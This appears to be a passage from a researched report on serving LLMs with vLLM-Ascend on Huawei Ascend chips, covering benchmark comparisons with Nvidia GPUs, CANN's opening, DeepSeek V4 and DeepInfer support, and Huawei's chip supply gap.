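The latency target alone can change measured throughput severalfold. Running DeepSeek-R1 with Huawei's own serving software, an Ascend 910C decoded 1,943 tokens per second when each token could take up to 50 ms, but only 538 when the limit was 15 ms. Prompt and output lengths also matter, because long prompts mostly test a chip's arithmetic speed and long answers mostly test its memory bandwidth.

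The basis matters because chips differ in price and power use. Shan and colleagues measured vLLM on Nvidia's B200 at nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt, with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 50 tokens per second for each user. They allow 2.17 kilowatts per GPU, including data-centre overhead, so this comes to a little under

500,000 × 0.00217 = 1,085 tokens per second per GPU.

Six weeks earlier, the figure was about 300,000 per megawatt. The change came from software alone, so a comparison should also give the date and the software versions.

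The exact variant of an Ascend 950 also matters. Shan and Patel (2026) report in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that the 950PR and 950DT have appeared in many variants, with different core counts and memory sizes. The 950PR they tested had 28 cube cores and 128 GiB of memory.

Multi-token prediction makes published figures harder to compare, because the number of accepted drafts varies with the text. A benchmark with easy text can therefore promise a speed that users never see. Huawei's CANN team avoids this by publishing the time for a full decode step, including the drafting. Readers then work out the speed for their own requests:

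time per token = time per step ÷ average tokens per step.

The average includes the token that the main model produces itself. If a step takes 30 ms, a user gets about 67 tokens per second at 2 tokens per step (15 ms each) and 50 tokens per second at 1.5 tokens per step (20 ms each).

Shan and colleagues call the method "very elegant", but it is easy to misread. At 1.5 tokens per step, Huawei's 30 ms per step is equal to an Nvidia figure of 20 ms per token, but someone who overlooks the different units may think the Ascend chip is slower.

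### Measured comparisons with Nvidia chips

No controlled comparison of vLLM on Ascend and Nvidia chips had been found by early December 2026. Yu reports throughput for vLLM-Ascend but gives no matching figures for Nvidia chips.

In June 2026, Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm, promised a like-for-like comparison of Huawei's chips with Nvidia's H200 and B200, using the same benchmark software. Shan and Patel's October follow-up measures the compute and memory performance of a 950PR and examines DeepSeek's software for Ascend, but its outline includes no comparison with either Nvidia chip. The promised results had not turned up elsewhere by early December.

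The most informative comparison available comes from DeepSeek, which tested the Ascend 950DT and the B200 with its own engine. Both tests spread the experts over 64 cards and used a context of 130,000 tokens, three drafts per step and an acceptance rate of 75%. The values are approximate because DeepSeek published the results as charts, and a columnist read the numbers off them for 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* ("Hardware 5.7 times apart, only 2.7 times when measured"). The table shows the decode values, with the speed per user calculated from the throughput.

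| Users per card | Ascend 950DT, tokens/s per card | B200, tokens/s per card | Ascend as share of B200 | Tokens/s per user, Ascend | Tokens/s per user, B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% | 338 | 363 |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% | 294 | 350 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% | 213 | 328 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% | 131 | 280 |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% | 71 | 186 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% | 39 | 108 |

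With few users, neither chip is working near its limits and the results are close. As the load grows, the B200's stronger hardware gives it a clearer advantage. By specification, it has about 5.6 times the Ascend chip's 8-bit arithmetic speed and twice its memory bandwidth.

Comparing the chips at the same number of users still overstates the Ascend's relative performance, because its users get slower answers. If a service must give each user at least 100 tokens per second, a B200 can serve 256 users and produce 27,600 tokens per second in total. The Ascend chip can serve somewhere between 64 and 128 users and produce between 8,400 and 9,150 tokens per second, about 30% to 33% as much.

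In prefill, the Ascend chip reached about 37% of the B200's throughput, and the share hardly changed as the batches grew. Tests of single operators give similar ratios. 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* that FlashMLA, DeepSeek's sparse-attention library, reaches 425 trillion operations per second in prefill on the Ascend 950 and 1,350 trillion on the B200. In decode, the figures are 372 trillion and 1,024 trillion. The Ascend 950 therefore reaches 31% of the B200's speed in prefill and 36% in decode.

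None of these ratios can be applied directly to vLLM-Ascend, because DeepSeek wrote its engine and operators for its own models, and vLLM has different schedulers and kernels on both chips. But DeepSeek's test suggests that Yu's peak of four streams was not a general limit of Ascend hardware. Throughput on the 950DT kept rising up to 256 users per card, although the 950DT is a newer chip.

The comparisons with other Nvidia chips are weaker. *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* (Uko, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that the 950PR has about 2.87 times the inference performance of the H20. Nvidia gave the H20 much less arithmetic power than its leading chips to comply with US export limits, so it is an easy chip to beat. A single ratio also doesn't show how the chips compare at a particular precision or latency target.

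Huawei's own serving software did better on DeepSeek-R1 than published results for the H100 and H800, but only per unit of the chip's rated arithmetic speed. This measures how well the software uses the chip, so a chip with a low rating can score higher and still serve fewer users.

Downing (2026) reports in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* that the Chinese developer MiniMax said its M4 model on the 950DT matched rival models on Nvidia's GB300, at 1,589 tokens per second per chip. This comparison used different models on different chips, and a model that needs less computation per token can make up for a slower chip, so the result doesn't show that the 950DT is as fast as the GB300.

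## Judging how far it frees Chinese AI from Nvidia's software

The speed tests measure the performance a buyer loses by leaving Nvidia's chips. Leaving Nvidia's software is a separate matter, and some layers of the software are more independent of Nvidia than others. An Ascend server runs no CUDA code, but it does run vLLM and PyTorch. Their developers built them largely on Nvidia GPUs, and new models and features still tend to work on those GPUs first.

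### Which parts still depend on work done for CUDA

| Part | What an Ascend server uses | Remaining tie to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Serving interface | vLLM | New features usually reach Nvidia GPUs first |
| Model code | vLLM's PyTorch models, some with replacements from the plugin | Developers often write and test it on Nvidia GPUs |
| Operators | CANN's library and the plugin's own operators | No shared code, but a new CUDA operator needs an Ascend version |
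| Compiler | CANN's compilers and Triton Ascend | Triton began on Nvidia GPUs |
| Communication library | HCCL | None in the code |
| Developer habits | PyTorch, and Ascend C for new operators | Years of experience with CUDA |

vLLM-Ascend's own code covers the middle of this stack, from the worker to the attention code and some of the models, and leaves the rest of the chip's software to CANN.

Relying on vLLM and PyTorch is less risky than relying on CUDA, which Nvidia owns, because anyone may copy and change the source code of the first two. A Chinese company that lost contact with their maintainers could keep using both, but it would have to write new features itself. Nvidia still has some influence over the open engines. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia structured the plan for optimizing DeepSeek V4 in SGLang, vLLM's main open-source rival.

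Because of this dependence, the plugin's developers have to update it constantly. They use an AI agent to help them keep up with vLLM's main branch, and in May 2026 they automated more of the routine steps. The agent still has to understand the changes to vLLM's interfaces, adapt the plugin's code and find out why tests fail, according to a note in vLLM Ascend's *vllm_ascend*, a copy of the plugin's repository.

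Chow and Chen note in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that the most advanced Chinese models still rely on US chips for training. vLLM-Ascend does not change this because it is only for inference.

### Huawei opens CANN

Huawei announced on 5 August 2025 that it would open CANN. For the compiler and the virtual instruction set, it promised only open interfaces. It said it would publish the source of the rest by the end of 2025 for the Ascend 910B and 910C, and open later versions as the chips came out. These terms are narrower than the full open-source release described in Xinhua's *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem* (2025).

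Huawei can afford to give the software away because it plans to make its money from hardware. Every operator an outsider writes for CANN makes the chips more useful. The exception for the compiler mattered, though, because outsiders could use the compiler to turn their code into chip instructions but could not change it.

Huawei has since opened part of that layer too. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* reports that in August 2026 the company presented the open-source release of AscendNPU IR, the foundation of its BiSheng compiler, along with Triton-Ascend. An intermediate representation (IR) is the form a program takes inside a compiler, between source code and machine code. Access to it lets outside developers connect other programming languages to the chip.

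Changing developers' habits takes longer. Huawei set up a technical steering committee for CANN in September 2025, according to its *Ascend* (2025). According to 中国青年网's *CANN开源开放打造AI人才培养和创新黑土地* (2026) ("Opening CANN to cultivate AI talent and innovation"), the community now offers free online development environments, a coding assistant that can write and repair operators, ranked programming exercises and joint courses with universities. Some partner companies have hired developers from the community.

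Huawei says the effort is working. 东方财富网's *华为：昇腾已跨过生态拐点 有能力有机会构建AI新生态* (2026) ("Huawei: Ascend has passed its ecosystem turning point") gives the company's figures for September 2026, which are more than 5,200 active users a month, with outside developers outnumbering Huawei's own. These figures show interest from outside the company, but not how many users can write a fast operator or how many have stopped writing for CUDA.

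The other half of the strategy, which Shan and colleagues describe, is to have operators, graph support, quantization and a deployment recipe ready whenever a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek releases a new architecture. A customer then has less reason to start on Nvidia chips and move to Ascend later.

### DeepSeek V4 as a test

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. Until then, Chinese developers had relied almost exclusively on CUDA, according to *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026). In V4's technical report, DeepSeek wrote that it had checked its expert-parallelism method on both Nvidia GPUs and Ascend NPUs, the first time it had put the two side by side.

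Within hours of V4's release, Huawei said that all its Ascend supernodes, which link many chips into one system, could run the model. It credited close work with DeepSeek beforehand. The CANN team published an optimization guide and benchmark figures the same day. Shan and colleagues report that Huawei chips have run part of DeepSeek's official service since launch, and they count CANN and CUDA as the only software stacks that supported V4 on day one. For V3 and R1, only CUDA had worked at launch.

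TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a much longer list, which includes the chipmakers Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads as well as Huawei. It also says that MetaX, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Alibaba's T-Head and Iluvatar CoreX had the smaller V4-Flash running.

The two accounts seem to apply different standards. Shan and colleagues found that V4 ran on AMD's MI355X at only one or two tokens per second for each user, so they did not count the chip. TrendForce gives no speeds, so its list could include chips that slow. Shan and colleagues publish no tests of Cambricon, Hygon or the others, which makes their count weak evidence about the smaller Chinese chipmakers, though it is good evidence about AMD. Cambricon's claim is the easiest to check, because the company adapted V4 through vLLM and published the code.

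TrendForce also calls V4 the first launch for which Chinese chipmakers were ready as a group. They had come close with DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp in September 2025, for which Tom's Hardware reported a recipe from the CANN team, an update to Cambricon's version of vLLM and support from Hygon.

A launch-day recipe is also much more limited than a released version of vLLM-Ascend. It gives the code and settings for one model on particular machines, whereas a plugin release has to work with many models and features. Maintainers promise to fix problems in stable releases.

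| Date in 2026 | V4 on Ascend | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | The CANN team's guide and benchmark figures | 0 |
| 3 June | First vLLM-Ascend release candidate with V4 in its notes | 40 |
| 16 June | Support for the Ascend 950 in the plugin | 53 |
| 16 August | First stable plugin release with V4, v0.23.0 | 114 |

vLLM could run V4 on Nvidia GPUs as soon as the model came out. That support also came as launch recipes, so the 40 days to vLLM-Ascend's first release candidate are a closer comparison than the 114 days to its stable release, which overstate the gap. Companies could run V4 on Ascend at once by following the CANN team's recipe, but they had to wait until at least June to run it in an ordinary vLLM-Ascend installation.

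### DeepSeek's own libraries and engine

DeepSeek went on to publish much of the missing layer itself. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend support for TileLang, a programming language for operators, together with five libraries. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* ("DeepSeek open-sources basic components for Huawei Ascend"), lists their jobs:

- DeepGEMM multiplies matrices.
- DeepEP moves data between chips.
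- TileKernels handles vector and memory operations.
- FlashMLA computes sparse attention.
- DeepSelect picks out the data that a later step needs.

Each has a counterpart that DeepSeek had already released for Nvidia GPUs. TileLang also started on Nvidia GPUs, and DeepSeek used it for most of the operators in V4's training. The Ascend version wraps Ascend C in simpler code, and DeepSeek says that every TileLang operator it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version. In *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限* ("DeepSeek opens an Ascend 'AI toolbox' to rival CUDA"), 龙 quotes the reasoning that an independent software ecosystem first needs a general language that is easy to program and still reaches the hardware's limits.

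A common language reduces the work of supporting two kinds of chip but doesn't eliminate it. DeepSeek keeps the Ascend versions of DeepGEMM and DeepEP in separate repositories, and it credits Huawei's engineers with extensive help.

On 20 October DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the inference engine behind its own service. It runs on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, but at release it supported only one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December DeepSeek added the code it uses in production on Ascend. In the announcement, reproduced in 金融界's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026) ("DeepSeek open-sources production-grade Ascend inference code"), DeepSeek said it hoped to help other teams deploy on Chinese chips.

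DeepSeek also published operating figures for V4.1-Flash on the Ascend 950DT. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) ("DeepSeek open-sources Huawei Ascend inference code") gives them in most detail:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Average input per request | 98,440 tokens |
| Share of input already in the cache | 97.2% |
| Prefill per card, new tokens only | 26,030 tokens/s |
| Prefill per card, cached tokens included | 929,600 tokens/s |
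| Median time to the first token | 277 ms |
| Output speed per stream | 137.9 tokens/s |
| Revenue per card at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan an hour |

The two prefill figures describe the same work. The larger one also counts text that the cards did not have to process again, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. Only 2.8% of the input was new, so for each token that a card computed, the service took in about 36:

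26,030 ÷ (1 − 0.972) ≈ 929,600.

The total depends heavily on the operator's traffic. If only half the input were cached and the card processed new tokens at the same speed, the total would be 52,060.

Caching is also much of the reason the first token arrives quickly. An average request had 98,440 tokens, of which about 2,760 were new. At 26,030 tokens per second, one card can process the new tokens in about a tenth of a second. Without the cache, it would take nearly four seconds to process the whole input.

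These are strong results for a real service, but they cover only two hours, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The revenue figure depends on DeepSeek's prices and leaves out the cost of the chips, electricity and staff.

### What DeepInfer means for vLLM-Ascend

DeepInfer shows that Huawei's Ascend 950 and its low-level software, CANN, can carry heavy traffic when a skilled team writes the engine for them. It is weaker evidence for the plugin.

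DeepSeek is not the only large user with its own engine. *DEEPSERVE* describes a commercial service that had run on a large Ascend cluster for more than a year with an in-house engine, FlowServe. Operators this large often have reason to write their own, because a small gain in speed saves them many chips. DeepSeek also uses its engine, DeepInfer, on Nvidia GPUs, so its choice doesn't reflect on vLLM-Ascend in particular.

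Most companies run more than one model and lack the staff to do their own tuning. They need an engine that runs Qwen, GLM and Kimi as well as DeepSeek, and the plugin is one of the few that do this on Ascend. Its closest competitor is probably SGLang, which also has an Ascend backend.

DeepSeek's code could also improve the plugin. DeepInfer's Apache 2.0 licence lets other projects reuse it, and the operator libraries are public too. vLLM's plan for V4 on Nvidia GPUs already includes work with DeepSeek's DeepEP and TileKernels. If vLLM-Ascend's developers do the same with the Ascend versions, ordinary users will get some of the speed of DeepSeek's code without changing engines. The risk is that DeepSeek's best work stays in DeepInfer, and the plugin runs DeepSeek's models more slowly than DeepInfer does.

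### Moving between Chinese chips

A company that leaves CUDA for CANN could end up as dependent on Huawei as it was on Nvidia. vLLM offers some protection because it also runs on other Chinese chips. Baidu's Kunlun chips, for example, have a plugin called vLLM-Kunlun, which connects to vLLM through the same interface as vLLM-Ascend. Its documentation includes tutorials for Qwen, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and guides to graph mode and quantization.

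A company that serves Qwen on Ascend could therefore move to Kunlun and keep its applications and much of its knowledge of vLLM. It would still need different drivers and operators, possibly new quantized weights, and a full round of testing. The plugins also differ in maturity. vLLM-Ascend's release notes list known issues, while vLLM-Kunlun's release notes page contains only the words "Coming soon".

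Some chipmakers don't use the plugin interface. Cambricon updated vLLM-MLU, a fork of vLLM, for V3.2-Exp, and Moore Threads used a separate software stack called FlagOS for V4. A fork can offer applications the same interface, but it risks delays, which is why Tenstorrent's engineers chose a plugin.

The shared interface also helps Nvidia, because an application that doesn't depend on the make of chip can move back to Nvidia GPUs as easily as it moved off them.

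### Is Huawei's ecosystem mature?

Shan and Patel judge that it is "already mature and well developed". They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's stack by 2028 or even 2027, partly because the two companies need each other: DeepSeek cannot buy enough computing power elsewhere, and Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own to prove its chips. Shan and Patel also cite pressure to build a fully Chinese ecosystem, which could cause the switch even if CUDA remained easier to use.

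The porting record is less favourable. Yu needed twelve patches to serve two models, although with an old version of the plugin. *ds4 ascend* records how one developer ported V4-Flash to two Ascend devices in a small separate engine, with new Ascend C operators for attention, the experts and several smaller steps. The developer also added a setting that stops the program if an operator is missing, because the program would otherwise silently run that step on the host's processor. One bug freed a table of position data while the chip was still reading it. All this was to get correct output, and the work on speed was still to come.

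However, bugs alone don't prove a platform is immature. Nvidia had a similar failure with V4 Pro in TensorRT-LLM, its own inference engine. One operator supported only the smaller model's internal size. Nvidia's engineers removed the error check without adding support for the larger size, and for more than a week the engine could corrupt the model's data without crashing. Shan and colleagues wrote the fix. vLLM and SGLang had run the model correctly from the start, so Nvidia's customers could use those engines instead.

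The number of working alternatives is a better test, and Ascend has fewer. Shan and Patel's judgement holds for DeepSeek, which has expert programmers, direct help from Huawei and models that Huawei tunes its software for. It holds reasonably well for a smaller company with an ordinary Qwen model, but not yet for a team with an unusual model architecture, which may have to write and debug operators that CUDA already provides.

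### Software cannot make up for missing chips

When DeepSeek released V4, Huawei's software was ready, but DeepSeek warned that throughput would remain limited until Ascend 950PR supernodes shipped in large numbers in the second half of the year.

Huawei has sold many chips since then, but demand has grown faster. Huawei said customers had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes by September, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Later that month, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei could not meet demand even in China.

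*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 6 million. It puts the Ascend 950 at about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300. On these figures, Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia this year.

The same gap appears when comparing single sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, yet by August the Horinger site had used about 11% of all the Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March.

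Better software gets more out of each chip, but not enough to close a 25-fold gap. If Ascend chips matched the B200's 1.7-fold software gain on V4 and Nvidia's chips made no further gain, the gap would still be about 15-fold. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, because US export controls keep the machines for making the densest chips out of China.

The 25-fold figure compares worldwide production, but Chinese companies cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips, which gives them a strong reason to adopt vLLM-Ascend. However, a company that can't get enough Ascend chips to replace its existing Nvidia GPUs will have to keep using those GPUs and its CUDA software.
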